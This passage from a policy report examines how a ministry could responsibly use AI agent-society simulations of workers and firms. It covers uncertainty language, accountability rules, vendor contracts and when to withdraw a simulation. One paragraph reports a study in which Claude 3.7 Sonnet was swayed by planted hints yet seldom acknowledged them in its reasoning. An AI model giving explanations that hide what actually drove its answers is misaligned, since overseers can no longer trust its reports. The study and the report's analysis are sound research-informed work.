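Ben Connah, secretary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, replied the same day in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026). Connah accepted that "established" was too definitive, and blamed the effort to condense 800 pages, but did not accept that the finding was any weaker. Hallett had relied on all the written and oral evidence, which consistently indicated that lockdown should have come a week earlier, and had used the model to illustrate that. On the second complaint, Connah answered that the paper had not made the comparison clear and that Ferguson's later confirmation "does not change the position".

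The UK Covid-19 Inquiry announced no change to the report's text and promised stronger checks on statistics in its summaries. Its *Inquiry Module Reports* page lists both letters beside the report, but no correction. In August 2026 the short version still contained the words "Modelling shows".

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics whose criticism GB News reported, object to more than the wording. They say that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions, and that many people had already cut their travel and contacts before 23 March. They also say, wrongly, that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a journal. *Science Translational Medicine* published the paper in July 2021.

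The point about behaviour is the serious one, because if infections were already falling by 23 March, the date of the legal order mattered less than the Inquiry implied. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), read to the Royal Statistical Society, re-examines the evidence that full lockdowns were necessary to reverse waves of infection, with new analyses for several European countries. It also criticises epidemic models for neglecting most of the variation between individuals. But a separate model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, suggests that moving both sets of measures a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June, well above the Inquiry's figure.

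The Inquiry had good reason to believe that earlier action would have saved many lives, because infections were doubling every three or four days. The figure of 23,000 fewer deaths had much weaker support, and the summary had room for an accurate sentence: "One model estimates that if the voluntary measures and the lockdown had each come a week earlier, about 23,000 fewer people in England would have died by 1 July 2020, with a plausible range of 10,000 to 33,000."

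### The IPCC's vocabulary

Climate scientists agreed on a fixed vocabulary for doubt years ago. IPCC authors use two scales. The likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

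The confidence scale, from very low to very high, describes how far the authors trust a finding. It combines their ratings of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and of the agreement between lines of evidence (low, medium or high). Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high.

People easily confuse the confidence scale with the likelihood scale. In 2021 the IPCC wrote that it could not rule out a sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and attached "low confidence" to the statement. The label means that scientists understand the ice sheets too poorly to say much either way. A hurried reader might take it to mean that such a rise is improbable, which a coastal planner may find less worrying.

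If the labour ministry uses the confidence scale, it should rate agreement by how many independent methods reach the same result, since five agent societies may provide little more evidence than one.

### How readers understand the terms

David Budescu and colleagues have tested the IPCC's likelihood terms on the public several times. In a 2009 experiment, they asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the intended probabilities. The estimates varied widely and were too close to 50%, so readers took "very likely" to mean something less probable than the IPCC intended. Their answers also depended partly on their politics and their views on climate change. Access to the official definitions did not solve the problem.

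In 2014 the group reported the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries. Printing the range beside the term, as in "very likely (90–100%)", brought readers' answers closer to the official meaning in every language tested, though many answers still fell outside the range. Michael Smithson, Budescu and colleagues found that negative terms such as "unlikely" cause more confusion than positive ones. Writers can avoid this by giving the probability that something will happen.

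Probability words also mean different things at different institutions. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "likely" means 55% to 75%, while the IPCC uses it for 66% or higher. An official who has worked with both scales could misread a report without noticing.

In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that adding a numerical range to a figure reduced trust in it only slightly. Vague wording, such as a remark that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower, reduced trust more. These findings may ease some press officers' concern that numbers and ranges make a government look unsure of itself. In a 2012 study by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, people used temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. Those who also received the probability of frost made better decisions and lost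 less trust when a forecast turned out badly.

The ministry should therefore print numbers beside any likelihood term. It should use these terms only for forecasts, because calling a scenario's saving "very likely" would repeat the Inquiry's mistake in different words.

### Agents that explain themselves

CovidSim produced curves and totals. An agent society can also produce a simulated manager's explanation of a decision, such as "I'll keep both payroll clerks until spring, because the software still gets overtime wrong." An official who reads fifty such explanations will find it hard to remember that none of them comes from a real manager's experience.

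The reason a simulated agent gives for a decision may not be what caused it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. If a simulated manager's choice depends on whether its persona is written as a list or a paragraph, the manager will probably still give a business reason for it.

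No published experiment seems to have tested whether watching an agent-society simulation raises officials' trust in it beyond what its accuracy justifies, but related studies suggest it would. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and all but one described the shapes as living things with motives. When Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks such as law school admission questions, adding an explanation made people more willing to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations from language models raised readers' confidence in the answers without making the answers more accurate.

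The evidence on stories is more mixed. Traci Freling and colleagues combined 61 papers comparing anecdotes with statistics and found that statistics were more persuasive overall. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally involved, as with a severe threat or a matter that affected them personally, which would include losing a job.

Chen argues that policymakers are the users most at risk of treating a simulation as a crystal ball, because modellers are already used to forming and testing hypotheses. Chen offers no experiment to test this, but cites work by Matthias Stadler and colleagues in which students who researched a topic by questioning a chatbot reasoned less deeply than others, even though the chatbot's answers were accurate. People who want an answer from a simulation also see disagreement between runs as a fault, whereas people exploring a problem can learn from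 it which conditions matter.

Li and colleagues designed the interface of WhatIf, the evacuation simulator, with that second attitude in mind. They developed it over 16 months with a university's emergency planners, who wanted to change an announcement or an exit and see the result before their meeting ended. Users can return to an earlier point in a simulation, make a different decision, and compare outcomes such as casualty rates between the branches. The planners also insisted on being able to ask individual agents why they had run in a particular direction, because they couldn't work out what to fix from totals alone.

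That last feature lets an expert spot an absurd agent, but it also carries a risk. The professionals who later tried the system built arguments from individual agents' cases, and a fluent but false reason could reach a plan that way. The study is too small to show which effect is stronger.

Two other designs have better evidence behind them, though neither was tested with an agent society. Jessica Hullman and colleagues (2015) replaced error bars with an animation in which each frame showed one possible result, and viewers judged more accurately how reliably one quantity exceeded another. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) made people commit to an answer, or wait, before seeing an AI system's suggestion. People then followed wrong suggestions less often than when they simply received an explanation, but they liked this design least.

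The ministry could combine these ideas in its briefing by having officials write down how many jobs they expect the rule to save, then showing them the results of single runs in quick succession, and only then letting them read what the agents said. The briefing should also show, side by side, what each simulated manager decided under each of the four base models. If a manager dismisses two clerks under one model and nobody under another, with sensible reasons both times, an official will understand the limits of the evidence faster than from a written caveat.

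### Forecasts that change the outcome

Telling people a forecast can change the outcome, an effect social scientists call reflexivity. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In a later survey of British medical students, 49% said AI made them less likely to choose radiology. If students act on such forecasts, hospitals will be short of radiologists whatever AI does.

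Experiments show that employers and workers respond to information they are given. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Tiziano Ropele studied Italian firms, some of which were randomly chosen to receive recent inflation figures. Firms that came to expect higher inflation raised their prices and cut employment. In Germany, Philipp Lergetporer and colleagues told randomly chosen workers how easily machines could do their jobs. Among workers in the most exposed occupations, this raised the share willing to retrain by about five percentage points. A gloomy forecast for clerical work might therefore lead employers to stop hiring clerks, which would make the forecast come true. It might also lead clerks to retrain and avoid the predicted unemployment.

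Simple arithmetic shows what this does to accuracy. Suppose clerical employment would fall by 6% if nobody published anything, and every point of decline in the published forecast prompts enough retraining to reduce the real decline by half a point:

> actual fall = 6 − 0.5 × published fall

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. If a ministry forecasts a 6% fall in employment, people's reactions might limit the fall to 3%, while a forecast of 4% might be followed by a fall of exactly 4%. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it exists whenever their reactions change smoothly with the published number.

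Governments do not adjust policy smoothly as forecasts change. Suppose ministers will pass the rule only if the forecast fall is above 5%, and the fall would be 3% with the rule and 6% without it. Any forecast above 5% then leads to a fall of 3%, and any other forecast leads to a fall of 6%, so the ministry cannot publish one number that turns out to be right. A pair of conditional forecasts, 3% with the rule and 6% without it, is right whether or not the rule passes.

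People may change their behaviour in response to a forecast, which is one more reason to score only the forecast for the scenario that happened. The death toll under lockdown, for example, is no evidence against Report 9's estimate for a country that did nothing. But forecasters can excuse any failure by saying that people reacted to their warning. After the year 2000 computer bug caused little damage, engineers credited the repairs, while sceptics pointed out that countries that had spent far less also had few failures.

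Before publishing a forecast, the contractor should write down who might react to it, in which direction and by how much, so that it can later blame a wrong forecast on people's reactions only if it predicted them. It can roughly estimate these reactions by adding the forecast to the agents' prompts, running the simulation again, and repeating this with each new result until the forecast and the simulated result agree. That estimate depends on a base model's predictions of how people respond to forecasts, which nobody has validated.

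A better test of whether publishing a forecast changes the outcome would use regional forecasts. The statistics office could record all 12 in a sealed file, publish six chosen at random, and later compare the errors of the two groups. If the published forecasts miss in a consistent direction and the sealed ones do not, publication probably had an effect. Twelve regions is a small sample, and news crosses regional borders. It would also be hard to justify hiding a severe forecast from the clerks it affects, so the method suits forecasts of small quarterly changes better than warnings of mass dismissals.

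### A one-page report

| Part | What to write |
|---|---|
| Type | Forecast, scenario or exploration |
| Result | The effect in one sentence, in percentage points and in jobs |
| Conditions | What has to be true, in the same paragraph as the result |
| Range | The lowest and highest plausible results, and which sources of doubt they cover |
| Tests | What the simulation matched in the real world, and how far the claim goes beyond that |
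| Omissions | The most important missing processes, and which way each would push the result |
| Confidence | The level, the evidence and agreement behind it, and what the term means |
| Dissent | Any reviewer's disagreement, with their own figure |
| Effect of publishing | Who might react, and how |
| Record | Version, date, next review, contact, and when and how someone will score it |

Suppose the review panel has left the ministry's headline result, a saving of 2 percentage points, unchanged. A press office might announce it like this:

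> Advanced AI modelling of 10,000 workers and 500 firms has established that the human review rule will save 20,000 clerical jobs. Independent experts have reproduced the result. As one manager in the simulation put it, "Checking each case made me realise how much we depend on Sandra."

The first sentence presents a scenario as a fact and leaves out its conditions. The 10,000 workers sound like a large survey, but the saving amounts to 20 simulated clerks. Reproducing a result is not evidence that it is true. Sandra is not a real person, and somebody chose her transcript from thousands.

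The same result, written to the template:

> This is a scenario, not a forecast. Suppose that in 2029 AI can do 55% of a clerk's work, the price of AI systems halves, and every firm complies with the rule. In the simulation, clerical employment then falls by 5% over two years with the rule and 7% without it, so the rule saves about 20,000 jobs per million clerks. The number of jobs saved depended on which AI model played the workers and managers and on the layout of its instructions, and was between 6,000 and 34,000 in 80% of comparisons. This range does not cover every source of uncertainty, and the ministry cannot give the probability that the real number lies within it. Confidence is low because the evidence is thin, not because the rule is unlikely to work. The simulation passed tests on firms where AI does about 15% of clerical work, but no data exist for 55%. It also assumes that firms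 cannot move work abroad and that managers review every decision properly, and both assumptions probably make the estimate too high. Two of the eight reviewers expect the rule to save fewer than 10,000 jobs, and their reasons are attached. Employers may change their hiring plans after reading this page. In 2030 the ministry will rerun the scenario with actual AI prices and compliance and publish the comparison. This is version 1.3, from June 2027, and the next review is in September 2027.

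The press office should reuse the first paragraph in full. If it has room for only one sentence, it can write, "In a simulation that assumes full compliance, the rule saved between 6,000 and 34,000 clerical jobs."

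## Assigning responsibility and setting rules

The ministry's one-page report names a contact, but that person only answers questions about the result. Someone also has to be responsible for the result if the rule leads to job losses. Governments and banks already have rules about who is responsible for a model and which checks it needs, although nobody wrote them for simulated people.

### The West Coast rail franchise

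The British rules grew out of an expensive mistake. In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would take over the West Coast rail franchise from Virgin. Bidders that looked financially risky had to offer a backup loan from their parent companies. Officials set the size of the loan with a model that tested each bid against 500 possible paths for the economy. They aimed to keep the chance of the franchise collapsing at 4.4%.

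The Laidlaw Inquiry, led by the businessman Sam Laidlaw, later found that officials had misread the model's loan figures, which were in 2010 prices, as future cash amounts. This understated the loans by about 50%. The model also assumed that a 1% fall in national income would cut revenue by about 1.4%, while the guidance to bidders used 1.8%. At 1.8%, the chance of collapse could have been about 30%. The inquiry found no record that anyone had audited the model.

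A committee then set the loans at its own discretion instead of following the published method, giving figures of £190 million for FirstGroup and £40 million for Virgin. The papers sent to the minister stated that the 500 scenarios had produced these figures. An agent society makes this kind of confusion easier, because an official can pick one run out of 240 and present it as the simulation's result.

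Atkins, the officials' technical adviser, raised concerns with them at least three times. Eversheds, their law firm, pointed out that the committee might have broken the department's own process. Nobody formally passed this up the department, and Eversheds dropped the matter because it thought the decision would not change. Virgin sought a judicial review, and the department found the flaws while preparing its defence. According to Local Government Lawyer's *DfT was aware of risk of legal challenge over West Coast franchise*, the transport secretary cancelled the competition on 3 October.

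### What the British rules require

*Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), by Britain's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office (NAO), blamed the cancellation on unclear roles and inadequate checking. The government also asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's top official, to review the models behind its decisions. His *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (HM Treasury, 2013) covered hundreds of models. It recommended that each important model have a single senior owner throughout its life, who would confirm that the checks were adequate and that users understood the model's limits.

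The AQuA Book followed in 2015. In the 2025 edition, the Government Analysis Function divides responsibility among four roles, each with one accountable person.

| Role | Duty | Who might do it at the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | States what the ministry needs and accepts the result as fit for purpose | The head of employment policy |
| Analyst | Designs and runs the work, and checks it first | The contractor's lead modeller |
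| Assurer | Checks the analyst's work independently | The chair of the review panel |
| Approver | Examines the evidence from both and signs off | The chief economist |

The UK government's *Government functional standard GovS 010* (2025) covers all analysis done for a department, whatever the technique, so it already applies to agent-society simulations. The department's most senior official, the accounting officer, has final responsibility and answers to Parliament. A senior officer should also approve any use of the department's established models for a new purpose.

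The amount of checking depends on the risk. On the scale in the NAO's *Framework to review models* (2016), a simple model with little at stake needs version control and testing by its developer, while a complex one behind a major decision may need an external audit. The ministry's simulation belongs at the top of that scale, because the method is new, the rule would affect a million clerks, and the ministry has little other evidence. If the risk stays high after every available check, the Government Analysis Function expects the department to consider dropping the work.

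For AI and other models whose workings nobody can inspect, it puts more weight on the design and on validation by subject experts. It also suggests testing predictions against known answers, which the ministry cannot do for a labour market in which AI does 55% of clerical work.

The publication rules also suit these simulations poorly. Departments should publish a list of their most important models every year, but they may leave out models that involve commercial interests or a policy still under development. If a ministry bought a simulation of a proposed rule from a private company, both exemptions could apply, and the public might not learn about the simulation until after the ministry had decided on the rule.

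### What American banks have to do

American bank supervisors first issued joint guidance on model risk in 2011, in a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, replaced that letter in April 2026.

Under the new guidance, a bank normally keeps an inventory of its models, including those under development, and validates each one before first use. If it has to use a model sooner, it should tell users about the limitations and restrict how they use it. It should also arrange "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. Using a model beyond its original purpose calls for fresh analysis.

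Most of this would suit the ministry. Before the fiscal watchdog could estimate tax revenue from the simulated job figures, someone would have to show that the simulation predicts wages well enough. The supervisors also ask banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. A government could do the same by listing which base model each ministry uses. Otherwise six ministries might rely on the same base model without noticing that a single fault could affect all their policies.

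However, the supervisors explicitly left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because these are new and changing quickly. A bank that built an agent society would have to decide for itself which controls to apply. The guidance is also voluntary, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three supervisors, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they plan to ask for information about how banks use generative AI.

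Banks can also learn from experience much more easily than the ministry can. A bank that predicts loan defaults sees thousands of outcomes a year and loses money on its own mistakes. The ministry will see only what happens in one country under one rule, and clerks will bear most of the harm from an error. Voluntary guidance is therefore less suitable for a ministry than for a bank.

### Laws on simulated evidence

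No major AI law seems to mention simulated populations as policy evidence. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and assessing asylum claims, but not forecasting how a rule would affect a labour market.

Courts have paid more attention to AI, though mainly to the evidence in individual cases. In 2025 a committee of the US federal judiciary published a draft rule that would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert testimony, even when no expert presents it. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council's consultation *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) covered topics such as witness statements and translation. Neither would govern what a ministry may rely on when it writes a rule.

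The most relevant professional guidance comes from pollsters. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, warns of particularly serious risks when researchers use simulated answers for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploration. It also says that researchers who use AI should disclose what it did, how they checked it, and how many humans took part, so a press release about the ministry's 10,000 simulated workers should state that no humans took part.

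Even with disclosure, someone must decide when a simulation is good enough to use. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* notes that tests comparing simulated and real opinion can reveal gaps, but that someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

### Three conditions for using simulations in policy

Luo and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose three conditions that a simulation should meet before it informs an important decision.

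One rule is that nobody should treat a simulation of a marginalised group as neutral technical output. Better data will not solve the problem, because the records reflect past discrimination. If employers had rarely promoted disabled clerks, simulated employers who passed them over would match the records well, and the ministry's impact assessment would present discrimination as a technical finding. Luo and colleagues would give such results a significant role only if the group had helped produce the data, the modellers had compared the agents with the group's own accounts, and the report described what the simulation misses. Otherwise the ministry should leave the group out and say so prominently.

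Another condition is that people should take part in simulations of themselves. Clerks would help choose the scenarios and outcomes, check the agents against their own experience, and receive the results in plain language with a formal way to dispute them. Luo and colleagues do not count a request for comments on the finished result as participation. Without participation, a simulation can turn a political question, such as how much job security is worth, into a technical one that only modellers can argue about.

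The remaining condition is accountability. Besides a record of who made each choice, Luo and colleagues want a way for affected people to challenge the simulation, and validation that the commissioner does not control. The British rules do not ensure independent validation. Under GovS 010 the assurer is accountable to the commissioner, and the AQuA Book allows one outside company to act as analyst, assurer and approver on the same project, as long as the analyst and assurer are different people. The ministry should have the chair of its review panel report to the accounting officer rather than the commissioner.

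Luo and colleagues also call on developers to publish development and deployment reports that explain who built the simulation, whom they consulted, why they consider the validation sufficient, and who should interpret the results. Developers would update the reports with each new use, recording where people have used the simulation and what went wrong. The ministry could then learn that the same product had failed for another client, which an assumption register would not show because it describes only one version of a simulation.

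A simulation's design can make responsibility easier to trace. In the care-home simulation by Zhong and colleagues, a language model assessed the residents' loneliness, but written formulas determined how much to change the services. Average loneliness ended at 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.687 when a language model set the services directly. The test used only one small language model and four seeds, so the size of the improvement means little. The design is useful mainly because an auditor can read the formulas. The ministry's contractor could similarly have the base model describe a manager's situation and use a written rule to decide dismissals from that description, though the description itself would remain opaque.

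### Cost, representation and delay

Participation would not cost much for one group. If 40 clerks spent a day choosing scenarios, a day checking the agents and half a day on the results, the ministry would pay for 100 days of their time. Repeating this for six marginalised groups would take 600 days, plus staff time to run the meetings.

Because of that expense, the ministry might leave a group out rather than work with it, which Luo and colleagues allow if the report says so. Leaving the group out prevents false findings, but the ministry might then approve a rule that helps clerks on average without knowing how it affects disabled clerks. If the ministry leaves out a group that the rule could harm, it should at least interview members of that group.

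Deciding who speaks for clerks is harder. A union speaks for its members, but the rule also affects agency workers, people who have already lost clerical jobs, and school leavers whom firms might have hired. The ministry could draw the 40 names at random from its labour force survey and add places for these groups. Employers are also part of the simulated population, and they should help choose the scenarios but not choose them alone.

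Luo and colleagues count any disagreement between the simulation and a community's own account as a failure of the model. This goes too far, because what clerks say about retraining is only a rough guide to what they will do. The ministry should investigate each disagreement and, where it can, check what people actually did. A right to object, like the one participants had in Prabhu's project, would at least reveal such disagreements.

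The conditions could also block useful work. The team looking for loopholes in the draft rule does not need 40 clerks to approve each run, and in an emergency there may be no time to design scenarios together. Luo and colleagues aim their conditions at simulations that inform consequential decisions, so the ministry can apply them more or less strictly depending on the use. They expect governments to adopt these tools slowly, which leaves time to agree on norms before bad habits form. They also warn that one visible failure could damage trust for decades, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power.

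### Misuse

An accurate simulation of a group can also help people who want to harm that group. Luo and colleagues give two examples. A crowd simulation that helps planners evacuate an event could show an attacker where to cause the most casualties. A simulation of how immigrants respond to social support could help a hostile government find the most effective way to deport them.

The ministry's simulation has similar weaknesses. Firms that want to avoid the rule could use its list of loopholes, and a firm could ask the simulated clerks which of them would accept dismissal most quietly. Present systems are poor at predicting individuals but better at predicting which of several messages will have more effect. Someone who wants to manipulate a group mainly needs to compare messages, so the poor predictions of individuals offer little protection against this.

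Inaccurate simulations can do harm too, because officials can cite them to justify decisions they have already made. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, also warned Karpas that if politicians ask AI what the public thinks and repeat the answer, people's views may shift towards an opinion that nobody held.

The ministry can reduce these risks without hiding everything. It could show the review panel the list of loopholes and publish it after drafting amendments to close them. It could keep the real persona data in a secure facility, log every question, and refuse requests to rank groups by how easily they could be pressured. An employer could still build its own simulation with a commercial base model, but it would not have the ministry's survey data and tested prompts, which would be the hardest parts to copy.

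### Contracts with simulation companies

If the ministry buys a simulation from a company, the company may keep its method secret. Research Live's *We’re quietly replacing evidence with synthetic confidence*, an opinion article in the market research press, argues that sellers of simulated audiences offer no real respondents to audit and no credible way to defend their numbers when challenged. Rothschild and colleagues add that outside platforms can hide changes to the underlying model. The ministry has to deal with both problems before it signs a contract, because it will have little bargaining power afterwards.

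| Subject | What the company agrees to |
|---|---|
| Audit | Experts named by the review panel can inspect the code, prompts and persona data |
| Logs | The ministry owns every request and reply, and keeps them for as long as the rule is in force |
| Base model | The company gives written notice of any change, then reruns the headline comparison on the old and new versions |
| Failures | The company registers each run before starting it, and the ministry may publish all of them |
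| Warnings | Any employee or subcontractor can write directly to the assurer, who must reply in writing |
| Reuse | The company cannot use the personas or tuned prompts for other clients |
| Errors | The company corrects its mistakes at its own expense and explains its method in court if necessary |
| Ending the contract | The company hands over a working version that runs on an open-weight model |

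The clause on warnings comes from the West Coast case. Laidlaw did not blame Atkins for failing to pursue its concerns, because Atkins's agreed role did not include getting them to senior officials.

Publishing failures matters because a company that tries enough set-ups can get a welcome result by chance. Suppose the rule has no effect on average in the simulation, and the company tries 12 set-ups whose results have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, as in the ministry's comparison. If the results are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the 12 will on average show the rule saving 1.8 points of clerical employment. That is close to the ministry's headline figure of 2 points, and a reader who saw only the best result would have no reason to doubt it.

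Government departments have published reviews of their own failures before. After the Department for Education made an error in school funding allocations for 2024–25, it commissioned and published an independent review.

Some companies will refuse these terms or charge more for them, and small start-ups may find them hard to meet. The ministry could accept a lighter contract for exploratory work whose figures it will not publish. Under either contract, it remains accountable for the quality of the work it buys, as the AQuA Book requires of commissioning departments.

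### Challenges in a consultation or in court

Courts have ruled on access to government models. In 2007 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' hours because the safety agency had not let the public comment on the method behind its crash-risk model. In 2008 England's Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE, which advises the National Health Service on which drugs to fund, to give Eisai, the maker of an Alzheimer's drug, a version of its cost model that Eisai could run. NICE had provided only a read-only copy during a consultation.

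A ministry that consults on a rule should expect critics to demand a simulation they can run. It can offer the code, invented personas, the version that runs on an open-weight model, and enough computing time for each serious critic to test a few changes. It should provide these on the day the consultation opens, because critics who receive them in the last week won't have time to use them. A company that insists on secrecy could make the consultation unlawful.

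English judges usually ask whether a decision was lawful, fair and rational, and are reluctant to decide whether a forecast was right. The ministry would therefore be safer with an uncertain simulation that it had described honestly to the minister than with a better one that it had misdescribed. Misdescription of this kind was the fault in the West Coast papers.

Before the consultation starts, the ministry should also have an official write a case for the rule that doesn't rely on the simulation. If that case is convincing, the rule could survive even if a court or a critic discredits the simulation. If the official can't make any such case, the minister is relying on the simulation much more heavily than a one-page scenario report suggests.

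### Three levels of use

The rules above can be combined into a scheme in which the checks depend on how the ministry uses the result.

| | Exploration | Scenario input | Regulatory evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Finding loopholes and questions for real employers, with no figures in public documents | One of several sources in an impact assessment, with its conditions printed beside it | The main reason for a rule, or the source of a number written into one |
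| Required checks | The idea appears with more than one prompt, seed and base model | An assumption register, an outside rerun, a robustness audit, comparison with real people, and review by the panel | All of these, plus four quarters of forecasts that beat a simple trend, agreement with a different kind of model, and a match with the measured effect of a similar rule or a trial |
| Affected people | The team consults them if it singles out a marginalised group | They help to choose scenarios and can dispute the results | The same, and they check the agents' behaviour |
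| Who signs | The lead analyst | The chief economist, after written advice from the panel's chair | The accounting officer, after the panel publishes its findings |
| Next check | Before anyone reuses the result | Every six months, and after any change of base model | Every quarter, and after any change of base model |
| Expiry | When the ministry finishes drafting the rule | After 12 months, unless the chief economist renews it | After 12 months, unless the accounting officer renews it |

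People could misread the scheme as a certificate of quality. Chen argues that nobody can say whether to trust a simulation while users treat it as a crystal ball, and an official signature could encourage them to treat it that way. The signature should therefore apply to one written claim, such as "the rule saved between 6,000 and 34,000 jobs in a simulation that assumes full compliance". A new claim from the same simulation would need a new signature.

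Suppose the ministry's simulation has passed its audit with every base model and persona format, and 40 clerks helped to choose the scenarios. It then qualifies as scenario input but not as regulatory evidence, because the contractor has tested it only on firms where AI does about 15% of clerical work, none of its forecasts can be checked against outcomes yet, and no country has tried the rule. The minister can cite the figures along with the conditions they depend on, but cannot present them as the main reason for the rule.

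To reach the highest level, the ministry could try the rule for a year in regions with a sixth of the country's clerks. Suppose that the rule would save 20,000 jobs nationally over two years, or 10,000 in one. Waiting for the trial would then cost about 8,300 jobs in the other regions. If the rule would instead destroy 10,000 jobs over two years, a trial would limit the loss to about 830 and so avoid about 9,170. With a probability p that the rule is harmful, the trial is worth the delay if:

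> p × 9,170 > (1 − p) × 8,300

This requires p to be above about 48%, even if one year of data is enough to reveal the harm. A minister who thinks the rule is probably good may therefore reasonably pass it with weaker evidence, provided the law includes a date for reviewing it. The levels limit what the minister can claim about the simulation, but a government sometimes has to act before anyone can produce strong evidence.

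### Withdrawing a simulation

The AQuA Book recommends a "sunset date", after which nobody should use a model without a new review. Some events should end or suspend the model's approval before that date.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The company changes the base model | Suspend the claim if the saving moves by more than 0.3 points in a rerun with 30 seeds |
| AI can do more clerical work than the highest value in the register | Withdraw the claim, because the simulation never covered these conditions |
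| Fewer than 33 of a year's 48 regional forecasts fall inside their 80% intervals | Suspend the claim and investigate |
| The company refuses an audit or loses the logs | Withdraw the claim from public documents |
| Another body wants to use the result for a different question | Treat the new use as unapproved until someone signs for it |

The threshold of 33 allows for bad luck. Well-calibrated 80% intervals should contain about 38 of the 48 results. If the results were independent, only about one well-calibrated forecaster in 50 would fall below 33. Results are not independent in a recession, so a low count should lead to an investigation before anyone withdraws the claim.

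The panel's chair could have the power to suspend a claim for 20 working days. Only the accounting officer could then restore it, and would have to publish the reasons. The minister should not decide whether to suspend a claim, because a minister who has defended the rule in public has a reason to delay.

A withdrawn figure can still affect later work. Luo and colleagues warn that once an imperfect result enters the policy record, modellers may treat it as an established baseline and adjust new simulations to match it. The ministry should therefore mark the figure as withdrawn in its archive and forbid contractors from using it to tune or test the next simulation.
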